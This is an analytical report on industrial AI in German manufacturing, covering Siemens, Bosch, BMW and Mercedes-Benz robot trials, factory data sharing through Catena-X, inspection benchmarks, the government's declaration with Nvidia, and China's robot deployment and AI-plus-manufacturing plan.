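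In Erlangen, Siemens generates lifelike pictures of good and faulty circuit boards from their digital twins, so engineers can set up the inspection before the first real board exists. According to the company's announcement, this can reduce engineering effort by up to 85% and time to market by up to 40%. A summary point at the top presents the reduction of up to 85% as a fact rather than a possibility.

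The starting point for the 85% is uncertain as well. Siemens said preparations used to take several weeks because its teams had to wait for prototypes. The dpa report described several hours of manual work, with production stopped, each time the boards changed. Both could be true if Siemens meant new boards and dpa meant new variants of existing ones. But waiting for a prototype takes little engineering effort, so an 85% cut could mean saving weeks of work in one case and a few hours in the other. The method seems to save time in Erlangen, but the percentage is probably not a reliable guide to savings at other factories.

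#### What Bosch is really spending

DW reported that Bosch was spending €2.4 billion on AI to improve quality control in manufacturing. Bosch itself announced more than €2.5 billion by the end of 2027; the amounts probably differ because euros were converted into dollars and back. Bosch's figure covers AI of every kind, including assisted and automated driving, where it hopes for annual sales of well over €10 billion by the mid-2030s. The announcement also features an oven that recognises about 80 dishes. Bosch gave no separate figure for factories, so the €2.5 billion doesn't show how much German industry invests in AI for production.

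Bosch's newer factory products are agents that detect faults and give advice. When a machine stops, a worker can ask the agent for help by voice or chat. The agent consults the manuals and the shift log, suggests a repair and records what happened so that other plants with the same machine can use the information, according to Bosch's *Hannover Messe 2026*. The title of one Bosch lecture at that trade fair, "Agentic AI is easy – the path to productive application is not", was more cautious than the product announcements there.

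### How one model controls a robot

A conventional factory robot repeats movements that an engineer has programmed. It is fast and precise as long as every part lies exactly where the program expects it. The newer robots use a general model that turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into movements. Researchers call this a vision-language-action model. It runs in a loop:

1. The cameras take pictures, and sensors measure the position of each joint.
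2. The model processes the pictures together with an instruction, such as "put the bracket in the holder".
3. It outputs the next short stretch of movement, perhaps half a second, as target positions for the joints and the gripper.
4. A conventional controller drives the motors and enforces limits on speed and force.
5. The cameras take new pictures, and the model corrects its course.

Because of the last step, the robot can still pick up a bracket that lies 3 centimetres to the left of its usual place.

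Developers train these models largely by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the images and movements, and the model learns to produce similar movements from similar images. BMWBlog reports that 20 demonstrations are enough for AEON, a humanoid robot that BMW is testing in Leipzig. That may be enough to get a robot working, but a car plant also needs it to be reliable. A robot that fails on 1% of the 700 parts it handles in a shift needs help seven times.

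In simulation, robots can practise tasks that would be too slow or dangerous to practise with real machines. A simulated robot can drop a thousand parts without damaging any. But no simulation matches reality exactly, and a model trained in only one virtual world may rely on details that are wrong, such as a floor with slightly too much grip. Developers therefore randomly vary friction, weight, lighting and camera position between practice runs. The model has to learn movements that work under all these conditions, and those movements may then also work in the real factory. Soft cables, oily sheet metal and tight fits remain difficult because their behaviour is hard to simulate. Developers usually finish the training on the real robot.

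#### BMW's trials

BMW first tested a humanoid robot in 2025, at its American plant in Spartanburg. The robot, Figure 02 from the company Figure AI, positioned sheet-metal parts for welding. According to BMW Group, it moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 operating hours over ten months and helped produce more than 30,000 cars.

That is 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds, and three parts per car. BMW described ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. Ten months of such shifts would total about 2,150 hours, so the robot operated for less than 60% of that time. It may have started gradually or had long breaks for repairs. BMW did not report how often people had to step in or how the robot's cost compared with that of a worker or a conventional robot. In August, Carscoops published an article titled *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

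BMW also found that movements trained in the laboratory transferred to the factory faster than expected. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish how well virtual training works, because a laboratory with a real robot resembles a factory much more than a simulation does.

In Leipzig, BMW is working with Hexagon to test AEON, a wheeled robot with a human-like upper body developed by Hexagon's robotics unit in Zurich. According to dpa-AFX's *BMW erprobt humanoide Roboter in Produktion* (2026), BMW tried the robot in the plant in December 2025, planned another test from April, and began the pilot phase in June. AEON is working on battery assembly and component manufacturing. BMWBlog wrote that two of the robots were due to reach full production by the end of 2026, though two robots would still be closer to a trial than to routine use. Siemens has also tested a humanoid robot in Erlangen.

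Transport robots, by contrast, are already routine. They get less attention than humanoid robots, but they deliver almost all the material to the line in the Spartanburg body shop.

#### What fleet software adds

A model controls a single robot, while fleet software coordinates many by assigning jobs, planning routes so that the robots don't block each other, sending them to charge and redistributing work when one breaks down. This coordination is convenient with ten robots but essential with several hundred, because they can cause a traffic jam if each takes its own fastest route. BMW's virtual factory helps by turning existing 3D scans into maps for the transport robots.

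If one robot learns to handle a new part, the operator can also use fleet software to copy the updated model to the others, an idea expressed in the title of Autohaus' *Einmal beibringen, überall können* ("Teach it once, and it can do it everywhere"). This works best when the robots have the same hands and cameras and the plants use the same data formats. BMW connected Figure 02 to its existing robot system through standard interfaces, and says that using AI effectively requires a common data model for all its production. eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026) presents the trials as a test of BMW's data and IT systems.

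#### Agile Robots

Agile Robots, the Munich company that trains its robot model in Telekom's data centre, makes robot arms, a robotic hand and a humanoid called Agile ONE. In March 2026, it announced a research partnership with Google DeepMind (Agile Robots, 2026). It builds Google's Gemini Robotics models into its machines, and data from the machines' work helps improve the models. The company, Germany's best-known young robot maker, therefore relies on an American general-purpose model while it develops its own.

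Agile Robots' chief executive, Zhaopeng Chen, said the company had installed more than 20,000 "robotics solutions" worldwide. That is the company's own count, and it evidently includes conventional products, since the partnership with Google had only just begun. The company next plans to build 1,000 to 2,000 compact humanoids in 2027, for research rather than factories, according to TechNode's *Agile Robots plans up to 2,000 research humanoids through Nvidia partnership* (2026).

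Investors are more confident than the results published so far justify. EconoTimes' *Agile Robots Raises $500 Million at $8.5 Billion Valuation* reported that the company raised that sum in November, in a round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank that included Nvidia. Its American competitor Physical Intelligence raised a similar amount, $600 million, a year earlier, so a lack of money is not holding Agile Robots back. Part of the money will pay for expansion in the United States.

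### Observed results and company estimates

The table separates what the companies observed from what they expect. The estimates for Bosch's agents come from its announcement for the Hannover trade fair, where Bosch was presenting the agents to customers.

| Use | Observed in operation | Company estimate |
|---|---|---|
| BMW, virtual factory | Collision check in 3 days, down from almost 4 weeks | Up to 30% lower production planning costs |
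| Siemens, Erlangen, production planning | No separate figure | Cost savings of up to 20% |
| Siemens, Erlangen, inspection | No separate figure | Up to 85% less engineering effort, up to 40% shorter time to market |
| Bosch, production and testing | Cycle times 15% shorter when new lines start up in Hildesheim; one component test in Feuerbach takes 3 minutes, down from 3.5 | Savings of six or seven figures a year per plant |
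| Bosch, agents | No separate figure | Almost €1 million a year from a single use; 10–30% lower costs in specific areas |
| BMW, humanoid robot in Spartanburg | More than 90,000 parts moved in about 1,250 hours | None |

The observed results are mostly smaller than the estimates and concern single production steps. Cutting half a minute from a test lets one test station handle 160 components in an eight-hour shift instead of 137, but this raises the factory's output only if testing was the bottleneck.

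Bosch's estimate of seven-figure savings per plant allows a rough calculation for the whole company, which has about 230 plants and had sales of €91 billion in 2025. If AI saved €1 million a year at every plant, Bosch would gain €230 million, or 0.25% of sales. At €9 million per plant, near the top of the estimated range, the gain would be 2.3% of sales. That is a lot for a company with thin profits, but far less than the cost disadvantage of up to 35% that European car suppliers report against Chinese competitors.

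### Correlation, cause and a strike in Poland

Ishansh Gupta of BMW wants causal models so that managers can ask, for example, whether to change suppliers during a strike in Poland. A model that learns only correlations can give the opposite of the right answer.

Suppose a German plant can buy a part from a Polish or a Czech supplier. Its records cover 100 weeks, 20 of them with strikes or other disruptions in Poland. The plant usually switched to the Czech supplier in those weeks and nearly always bought from the Polish one in the other 80. The invented figures here show how much of its planned output the plant achieved.

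| Weeks | Polish supplier | Czech supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 80 calm weeks | 98% (72 weeks) | 98% (8 weeks) |
| 20 disrupted weeks | 70% (4 weeks) | 90% (16 weeks) |
| Average of all weeks | 96.5% | 92.7% |

The plant produced less in the weeks when it bought from the Czech supplier because disruptions both reduced output and caused the switch from the Polish supplier. In a disrupted week, switching raises output from 70% to 90%. A model based only on data about suppliers and output would miss this benefit and lead managers to stay with the Polish supplier.

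A causal model includes an explicit assumption about what influences what, in this case that disruptions affect both the choice of supplier and the output. It then compares the suppliers under the same conditions, which reverses their ranking even though the records are the same. The plant's expected output would be 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 90 = 96.4% if it always bought from the Czech supplier, and 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 70 = 92.4% if it always bought from the Polish one.

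The arithmetic is easy, but the assumption behind it is hard to justify. If the plant never recorded the disruptions, no calculation can separate their effect from the supplier's. The same is true of any other unrecorded influence, such as a shortage of lorry drivers that affects both countries. Four weeks of data on the Polish supplier during disruptions is also very little evidence. A strike longer than any in the records would again take the model outside the range of its data.

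Gupta is right about supply chains, but his argument would not hold for much of what happens inside a factory, because a physical simulation is already a causal model. An engineer who makes a bracket thinner in Simcenter can calculate the effect from equations, even if no one has built such a bracket. BMW's collision check needs no data from past collisions. No comparable equations exist for how a supplier, a union or a competitor will react.

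Even for the strike, managers could answer part of the question with a spreadsheet. If the plant has parts for six days and the strike lasts ten, it will be short for four days unless someone else delivers. To work this out, the company has to know which of its parts depend on Poland. It usually knows this for its direct suppliers, but often not for the firms that supply them, and even a better model can't account for a supplier that nobody entered in the data.

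## Factory data and specialised models against general-purpose AI

German manufacturers hold data that nobody else has, but it gives them a smaller and less lasting advantage than Chancellor Merz suggests. Firms have to clean and label much of it before they can use it to train a model. Recent tests also indicate that a general model often needs little local data to do a factory task well, so a decade of records may be worth little more than one well-labelled year. German firms have a stronger case for an advantage in the last step, which is fitting a model to a particular machine and taking responsibility for the result.

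### What the data is and who controls it

At the October summit in Berlin, Merz called the data already in German companies "a real secret and a real advantage", as Stanciuc reported. That data includes very different kinds of records.

| Data | Example | What a model could learn | Usual obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor series | Vibration of a pump, once a second | When a bearing starts to wear | Few failures, and often no note of what happened |
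| Drawings | Dimensions and tolerances of a gearbox housing | What the part will cost to make | Old drawings are scans, and new ones give away the design |
| Fault logs | "Belt slipped again, tightened" | Which repair usually works | Every technician uses different words |
| Orders | Who bought which part, when and at what price | How much to produce next month | They show competitors the customers and prices |

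Under German law, data cannot be owned the way a machine can. Whoever holds the data controls it, within the limits of contracts, trade-secret law and privacy law. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has also given the user of a connected machine a right to the data the machine generates. Under the Act, the manufacturer needs a contract with that user before it may use the non-personal data.

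If a family firm sells a bottling machine to a brewery, the brewery can decide whether the firm may train a model on the machine's vibration data. The firm has its own drawings and test records, but its customers, many of them abroad, hold most of the sensor data that would help it.

Even a firm that controls its data usually has to prepare it. One machine may record oil temperature every second in a column called "T1", and another every minute as "Temp_oil", with a clock that runs five minutes slow. A program that joins the two tables without correcting for these differences will match faults with the wrong readings. Missing labels are harder to fix. Old vibration data may show that a pump shook more in March 2019, but unless a technician wrote down the reason, nobody can tell whether a bearing had cracked or someone had moved the sensor.

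Faults are also rare. A firm with 40 similar pumps that each break down once every five years will have 80 breakdowns in a decade. If these have four equally common causes, the firm has 20 examples of each, and fewer if it replaced the sensors halfway through. Fifty such firms together would have 1,000 of each. This is the best argument for pooling data, since most Mittelstand firms are too small to own 40 pumps.

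Firms have good reasons not to share their factory data. For example, the force and temperature curves from a forging press could come close to showing a competitor how to make the part.

### How Catena-X moves data between companies

The best-known German answer is Catena-X, a data network that carmakers, suppliers and software companies founded in 2021 and put into operation in 2023. It has no central database. If a carmaker finds that a seat-belt buckle breaks, for example, it can trace the faulty batch of steel like this:

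1. Each company keeps its data on its own servers, or with a provider it chooses, and runs a "connector", a program that handles exchanges.
2. The network gives each company a digital identity, so a connector can check who is asking.
3. The steel supplier lists its batch records in a catalogue and sets conditions, for instance that the carmaker may use them only to investigate quality problems.
4. The carmaker accepts the conditions, and the two connectors record the agreement.
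5. The supplier's connector sends the records in a standard format that the carmaker's software can read.

The conditions work mainly as a contract. Once the carmaker has the records, the software cannot fully prevent misuse.

This design suits tasks such as tracing parts or calculating a product's carbon footprint, which need a few exact records from each company in a supply chain. Training a fault detector, however, requires large amounts of raw data from many similar machines, often owned by competitors. A company could offer such data through its connector, but Catena-X gives it no particular reason to.

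The association behind Catena-X had around 200 members in 2025, while Germany has tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses. Membership is only a rough measure of how many companies use the network, because non-members can also exchange data through it and some members have barely started to use it. Manufacturing-X extends the approach to other industries, largely through government-subsidised projects.

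Federated learning could pool what firms have learned without pooling their records. Every firm trains a copy of the same model on its own data and sends only the model's adjusted numbers to a coordinator, which averages them:

θ = Σ (nₖ / N) × θₖ

Here θₖ stands for the numbers from firm k, nₖ is how many examples that firm has, and N is the total number of examples. A firm with 300 examples counts three times as much as a firm with 100. The raw data never leaves the factories, though the numbers can still reveal something about it. The firms must first agree on formats and labels.

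### Specialised and general models on the same tasks

Whether pooling data is worth the effort depends on how much data a good model needs, and visual inspection offers the clearest comparison. MVTec, a Munich software company, publishes the MVTec AD test, which has photographs of 15 kinds of object and surface, from screws to leather. The training photographs show only good examples. The usual measure is the probability that a system gives a random faulty item a higher anomaly score than a random good one.

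In 2022, Roth and colleagues scored up to 99.6% with PatchCore, a method that compares new photographs with details stored from about 240 good ones per category. *AnomalyDINO*, by Damm, Laszkiewicz, Lederer and colleagues (2025), reported a score of 96.6% using just one good photograph per category. Their method required no training and relied on DINOv2, a general image model from Meta.

The remaining three points matter in a factory because, given 1,000 pairs of one good and one faulty part, the one-photograph system would rank about 34 pairs the wrong way round and PatchCore about 4. However, a German factory's competitor in Korea can also take 240 photographs of good parts in an afternoon. PatchCore also depends on a general image network that other researchers trained on everyday photographs, so even the more specialised method gets much of its ability from general data.

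Knowledge of a particular factory could help more when faults are harder to detect in photographs. Heckler-Kram and colleagues (2025) introduced *MVTec AD 2*, a dataset of more than 8,000 pictures that include transparent and overlapping objects and changing light. On these pictures, leading methods averaged less than 60% on a measure of how accurately they outline a fault.

General-purpose models that can read images did worse on a different kind of inspection test, *MMAD* (Jiang et al., 2025), which has 39,672 questions about 8,366 industrial pictures. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, answered 74.9% correctly, which the researchers judged far too low for industry. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is several generations old, so its score is a poor guide to what the strongest models can do now.

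Specialised models achieved their best result on engineering drawings. In 2024, Khan and colleagues trained Florence-2, a small open model from Microsoft, on 400 drawings to extract the permitted deviations in a part's shape and position. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and invented entries, was 52% higher than the better score from two commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The group used 1,367 drawings for *From Drawings to Decisions* (2025). Its best model found 99.2% of the entries, but about one in nine entries it produced was wrong, so someone would still have to check them.

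This is good evidence for Krüger's belief in small models. It does little to show that Germany has a data advantage, because the researchers worked in Singapore and any mid-sized engineering firm in the world has 1,400 drawings.

Research at a German university has weakened the case for German data where that data consists of tables, such as fault counts or orders. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes TabPFN, a model trained at Freiburg on millions of artificial tables. TabPFN can predict missing values in a new table of up to 10,000 rows without further training, using only the rows it is given. In 2.8 seconds it outperformed a combination of the strongest earlier methods tuned for four hours on the same data. Most of the test tables did not come from factories, but they were small, like the tables small firms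 have.

The evidence on forecasting is mixed. Hoo, Müller, Salinas and colleagues (2025) applied TabPFN to time series, and it matched an Amazon forecasting model 65 times its size. But a year earlier, Tan and colleagues tested three forecasting methods built around language models on data that included the temperatures of electrical transformers. Removing the language model usually improved the forecasts. Training on many numerical series, even artificial ones, apparently improves forecasts of sensor data far more than training on text, which helps little.

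*NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) describes Kumo, a family of open models that Nvidia offers for forecasting and detecting anomalies in business data. Developers can use the models as they are, or train them further on their own data when they need better results. A firm would no longer have to build a separate system for every task. Briski also cites the quantum-computer maker IQM as evidence that specialised models can outperform large general ones, in this case at calibrating processors.

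### A humanoid robot on Mercedes-Benz's lines

Robots provide the strongest evidence against the data argument. On 10 November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a new Google DeepMind model for controlling robots. Google had tried it with Mercedes-Benz and the American robot maker Apptronik at car plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, near Stuttgart.

Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 picked loose metal brackets out of a bin and put them into containers in the order the production line needed them, a job called kitting. One Google model kept track of the work while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

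An American robot running an American model did a German factory job, and decades of German machine records were probably of little use for it. A robot learns to grip a bracket from camera images and movements, and a vibration log contains neither. Gasgoo does not report how much practice the robot had with Mercedes brackets. If it needed a lot, access to real factories is still valuable, but a German manufacturer gave that access to Google.

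The trial is weak evidence about routine production. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that the lines were in use but that Google had not disclosed the number of attempts, their duration or the line speed. With 48 successes in 50 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 99%, while 480 in 500 would narrow the range to 94% to 97%.

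Even a success rate of exactly 96% would mean frequent interruptions. At 72 parts an hour, the pace of BMW's robot in Spartanburg, a robot that fails on 4% of its parts would need help about every 20 minutes. If the 96% refers to single brackets and failures are independent, only about two-thirds of ten-bracket kits would be free of errors. An unnoticed wrong bracket is more serious than a dropped one because it could end up in a car.

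The result also comes from one fairly easy task. The previous version of the model, from July 2026, succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb and 36% of the time at screwing one in, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Google reported that version 2.5 raised success rates by 30% to 100% over earlier baselines in more than 200 laboratory tasks. If the 36% was one of those baselines, even doubling it would leave the robot failing 28% of the time.

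Mercedes-Benz was already testing Apollo robots for carrying components and helping workers in Berlin in March 2025, according to Autocar's *Mercedes-Benz begins using AI robotics to make its cars* (2025). The move from a test site to working production lines took 20 months, and the project is still a proof of concept. That is slower than the announcements suggest, but fast for a factory, which may run the same machines for 20 years.

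German companies take part in this development too. Google also tested the model on Franka Duo, which has two arms from Franka Robotics. Franka's parent company, Agile Robots, already supplies data for Google's models from its own machines. Each such partnership moves some German factory experience into a general model that foreign manufacturers may also use.

### A general-purpose model at the controls

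Gemini Robotics 2.5 is general in that one model handles many robots and tasks, but Google built it for robots. Language models used mostly for text and code lack that specialisation. In Anthropic's robotics tests, they mostly failed when they had to move the joints themselves, but they could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot. Anthropic concluded that such models could not yet control humanoids without a trained controller, though newer models had made real gains. A factory that put a language model in charge of a humanoid would therefore still need a specialised model for the movements.

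General-purpose models can also program robots. The Decoder reported that CaP-Agent0, an AI agent that writes control code from basic commands, matched or beat human-written code on four of seven tasks. This could threaten the German firms whose business is programming factory robots. Their old projects contain useful examples, but the agent did well on most of the tasks without them.

### What a general model still needs from a factory

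Supporters of the German strategy can reply that a capable model is only one part of a working system. Bitkom (2026) argued that physical AI creates value only when machinery, sensors, models, data and safe operating processes work together, and that Germany is strong at combining them. Bitkom represents companies that sell some of these parts, but the Mercedes-Benz trial supports the point. Somebody had to choose the task, bring the brackets to the robot, tell it the order of the cars on the line and decide what happens after a failure.

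A general-purpose model may recognise a bracket, but it needs local data to apply a particular plant's rule that brackets with a scratch longer than 2 millimetres are rejected, or to classify the noise from one of its presses as normal on cold mornings. Often only experienced workers know such details, so old records are only a partial substitute for asking them.

Suppliers of industrial AI also face liability for its mistakes. If an inspection system passes a cracked brake component, the carmaker will turn to the supplier that signed the contract, and the supplier can hardly defend itself by blaming a general-purpose chatbot. It has to test the model on its own parts, set limits and keep records. German machine builders have long experience of guaranteeing how equipment will perform, and customers may pay more for that guarantee than for the model behind it.

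Firms can also keep their data while using general models by downloading an open-weight model, training it further on their own records and running it on a computer in the factory. Briski presents Nvidia's open models as a foundation that customers can adapt with local data on infrastructure they control. The technical claim is sound, although Nvidia profits because the models promote its chips. The Singapore drawings study did much the same with a model from Microsoft.

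The reply is a good argument that German firms will have work to do, but it does not show that their data is a lasting national advantage. A Chinese or American machine builder can adapt the same open model with its own data and workers. Germany's advantage would then depend on the quality of its engineers and on its existing customers, and competitors can catch up in both.

### The declaration of 19 October 2026

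The federal government has nevertheless made industrial data the basis of a joint project with Nvidia. The economy and research ministries signed a declaration of intent with the company at the Berlin summit on 19 October 2026. They want to "systematically bring industrial AI into widespread use" and build an industrial AI ecosystem in Europe, according to Telecompaper's *Germany cooperates with Nvidia to advance physical AI*.

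The declaration concerns models for physical AI, which ntv's *Bund kooperiert mit Nvidia bei Entwicklung von KI-Robotik* (2026) describes as models for robots and industrial plant. The government wants specialised, open industrial models that draw on German data and on the knowledge of manufacturers and engineers. Its stated goals are productivity, competitiveness and technological sovereignty, and the intended beneficiaries include small and medium-sized companies, according to EconoTimes' *Germany Seeks to Bring Smaller Firms Into NVIDIA Physical AI Plan* (2026).

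The developers would not start from nothing. The government named two families of Nvidia models as possible starting points:

- **Nemotron** consists of open language models that can also read images. A version trained on maintenance manuals and fault logs could advise a technician on a repair.
- **Cosmos** consists of "world models", which learn how physical scenes look and change. Developers use them to generate training material for robots and vehicles, or artificial pictures of defective products.

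It is unclear how firmly the two sides have committed to the open models. The report on smaller firms described them as one focus of the declaration, while EconoTimes' *German Ministries Sign NVIDIA Declaration to Develop Industrial AI Models* (2026) described them as a plan the government had presented separately.

Plattform Industrie 4.0, a network of policymakers, companies, researchers and trade groups, is to bring smaller firms into the project. It is well suited to tackling incompatible formats because it has worked for years on a standard digital description of machines. But it can only invite firms to contribute data, and machine builders that distrust their competitors may not trust a network that includes them.

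Neither side published a budget or a timetable. Four days before the signing, the business newspaper Handelsblatt had reported on an earlier proposal for public investment in the hundreds of millions of euros, under which the German government would pay for computing capacity and training in Telekom's cloud. The government may have dropped that plan or still be negotiating it. A small fraction of the proposed sum would pay for many training runs for robot models. The larger expense would probably be collecting, cleaning and labelling data from hundreds of firms, and it is not clear from the announcements who would pay for that.

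The economy ministry invited companies to propose industrial AI projects by January 2026 for a European programme worth more than €1 billion. The programme also covers foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt for many tasks. According to Bayern Innovativ's *BMWi launches AI initiative for industry*, a company's own project must exceed €50 million and a joint project generally €20 million. A family firm with 200 employees could therefore take part only as a junior partner.

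The companies linked to the Nvidia project are not typical of the Mittelstand. *Federal Government announces AI partnership with Nvidia* (2026), published on the government-backed site deutschland.de on the day of the signing, lists Siemens, Audi and Black Forest Labs, a developer of image-generating AI, among about a dozen expected participants. Nvidia also plans to invest undisclosed amounts in four German start-ups, of which only Agile Robots makes products for factories.

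At the summit, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned Germany against giving its knowledge and value away to other countries, according to Schwarzwälder Bote's *Wirtschaftspolitik* (2026). Open industrial models would make this difficult to avoid, because Chinese competitors could download any model to which German firms had contributed their best data.

The ministries could reduce the problem by publishing a model with general industrial skills and letting each firm train a private version on its most sensitive records. That would probably help small German manufacturers, which could not build such a model alone. But a firm with unusually good data would still gain most by contributing none of it and using what others provide. Merz's appeal to firms to share their data does not change that incentive.

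## China as a rival in manufacturing

China challenges Germany's industrial AI strategy more directly than the United States does. American companies mostly sell German manufacturers chips, models and cloud services, while Chinese companies compete with them in cars, machines and chemicals and are adding AI to their own factories. China installs 14 times as many factory robots a year as Germany. Better factory software can offset some of China's cost advantage, but probably less than the part that comes from the cheap yuan. Chinese firms can also use similar software.

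### The "AI + Manufacturing" plan

China's current policy appeared on 7 January 2026. Eight government bodies wrote it, and the Chinese Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) sets these targets for 2027:

- deep use of three to five general-purpose large models in manufacturing
- specialised models for every industrial sector
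- 1,000 advanced AI agents for industry
- 100 high-quality industrial datasets
- 500 typical applications in widespread use
- 1,000 "benchmark" companies for others to copy
- two or three companies with enough global influence to lead whole networks of suppliers and customers

China's plan includes most of what German supporters of industrial AI want. It calls for both small models tailored to niche industrial settings, as Krüger does, and large models that work with them. German experts, by contrast, disagree about which kind to fund.

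China also has more ways to obtain factory data. Merz can only appeal to family firms to provide access. The Chinese ministries encourage large state-owned companies to go first and offer their plants for large-scale AI trials, and the government, as owner, can also require this. For small firms, the ministries suggest that local governments hand out "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers", and they want teams of experts to visit industrial parks. Telekom found in Munich that small manufacturers need this kind of help more than chips. The main text of the plan includes no budget for any of these measures.

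Separate plans cover individual industries and regions. Xinhua's *China unveils plan to promote digital transformation of machinery industry* (2025) describes a plan for large machinery makers to essentially complete a round of digital transformation by 2030. Shanghai wants 3,000 manufacturers to adopt smart applications, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to enhance linkage between AI, manufacturing* (2025). Jiangsu, the province north of Shanghai, plans to have assessed by 2027 how every industrial company above a certain size could use AI, according to the Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Jiangsu Issues Implementation Plan for "Artificial Intelligence + Manufacturing"* (2026).

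Jiangsu also plans around 100 industrial datasets, the same as the national target, so either the national target is very easy or the province counts datasets more generously. The number of datasets and agents doesn't show whether factories make better or cheaper products, and officials who have to report 1,000 agents may relabel existing software. The plan is therefore good evidence of China's goals but not of what its factories will achieve.

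### More robots in total, fewer per worker

Factories worldwide installed about 603,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59% of them in China, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the International Federation of Robotics' summary of its latest yearly World Robotics report. The United States came second with almost 38,500. Germany came fifth with 24,800, according to dpa-AFX's *Autoindustrie bremst Robotik-Ausbau in Deutschland* (2026). China's metal and machinery industry alone installed 78,700, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), more than three times as many as all of Germany.

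At the end of 2024, the date of the latest totals for both countries, China had 2,027,000 factory robots, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). Germany had 6.0% of the world's 4.66 million, or about 280,000. But Germany has more robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers than China. Interempresas published the federation's figures for 2025 on this measure, known as robot density, in *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur* in November.

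| Measure | China | Germany | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New robots, 2025 | 354,000 | 24,800 | International Federation of Robotics; dpa-AFX |
| Change from 2024 | +20% | −8% | International Federation of Robotics |
| Robots in use, 2024 | 2,027,000 | about 280,000 | International Federation of Robotics |
| Robots per 10,000 workers, 2025 | 193 (19th in the world) | 469 (3rd) | Interempresas |

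The two measures differ because China has so many workers:

density = robots in use / manufacturing workers × 10,000

China had 166 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2024, compared with 449 in Germany. China had seven times as many robots as Germany, but its density was lower because it had nearly 20 times as many manufacturing workers. The densities and robot counts imply about 122 million workers in China and 6.2 million in Germany.

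Total stock matters most to companies that make robots, since a large home market lets them spread development costs over more machines and learn from more customers. Density better indicates how much work robots do in an average factory, but it is an average over 122 million people, and automation varies widely between factories. A new Chinese car plant may be as automated as one in Leipzig, while millions of people elsewhere in China sew clothes by hand.

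After new Chinese labour data appeared, the International Federation of Robotics lowered its figure for China's 2024 robot density from 567 to 166, as RoboticsTomorrow's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* reported in April 2026. The old figure, which implied a workforce of only 36 million, was well above Germany's, so China had seemed to lead on both measures. Claims that Chinese factories are more automated than German ones often rely on the old figure and are out of date.

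China is catching up, though. Its robot density rose by 16% in 2025, compared with 4% in Germany. If both rates continued, China would match Germany in about eight years. Germany still installed more new robots per 10,000 workers, about 40 compared with 29 in China. But Germany's density rose by only 20, so roughly half of its new robots must have replaced old ones. China's density rose by 27, almost as much as it installed.

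#### Who supplies China's robots

Chinese companies supplied 55% of the robots installed in China in 2025. Their share was about 28% roughly a decade earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics, and in the metal and machinery industry it had reached about 90% by 2024, leaving little of that market for German robot makers.

However, Chinese suppliers' overall share fell from 57% in 2024, because their sales grew by 15% while those of foreign suppliers grew by 27% (Popa, 2026, *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*). Foreign companies sold about 159,000 robots in China, more than six times the size of the German market. Chinese and foreign carmakers in China bought a record number of robots that year, which may explain the change if they prefer foreign brands. One year of data is not enough to establish a trend.

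China's output of industrial robots in August 2026 was 34.6% higher than a year earlier, according to 环球网's *新安装量达35.4万台，中国保持全球最大工业机器人市场的地位* (2026). In the same article, Song Bin, a vice-president of the Chinese robot maker Rokae, said that its robot arms were certified to run for an average of 80,000 hours between failures. A plant running 1,000 such arms around the clock would have a breakdown about every three days on average. Song admitted that such reliability impresses people less than robots doing somersaults, but considered it closer to what factories need.

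### Humanoid robots and AI in use

China clearly leads in the number of humanoid robots it builds. Unitree of Hangzhou said it shipped more than 5,500 in 2025, and AgiBot of Shanghai announced its 5,000th in December of that year. Agile Robots, by comparison, plans 1,000 to 2,000 in 2027. The Chinese figures come from the companies themselves. Many of the robots went to laboratories, schools and shows, which the ministries want to change. Their plan includes training grounds for humanoids and model production lines where the robots would work first.

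The International Federation of Robotics predicts in *China Makes "AI-Powered Robots" Core of National Strategy* that factories will not use humanoids en masse as all-purpose helpers in the near or medium term. The federation represents makers of conventional robots, so it has some stake in this forecast, but BMW's small trials also support it. For now, China's high output of humanoids shows that it can build the hardware cheaply and in large numbers. If general models for controlling robots become reliable, Chinese companies will already have the production lines to build humanoids that use them.

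There is less evidence on AI inside ordinary Chinese factories. In 2025 the industry ministry reported that 230 factories in its "excellence" class had raised production efficiency by 22% on average and halved their defect rates. Those gains are bigger than most German companies have reported. But the ministry runs the programme and chose the factories for their excellence, so the figures show what the best Chinese plants may have achieved and are weak evidence about the rest.

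### German trade with China

German goods exports to China fell by 9.3% in 2025 to €81.8 billion, 23% below their 2022 peak. Car exports fell by 66% over those three years, to their lowest level since 2009, as Barkin and Williams reported. China nevertheless became Germany's largest trading partner again in 2025, with total trade of €251.8 billion, according to Destatis' *China is Germany's most important trading partner once again in 2025* (2026). This was because Germany bought so much more from China than it sold there. osna.fm's *China Surpasses the U.S. as Germany's Largest Trade Partner in 2025* put the gap at €89.3 billion but mistakenly called it a surplus.

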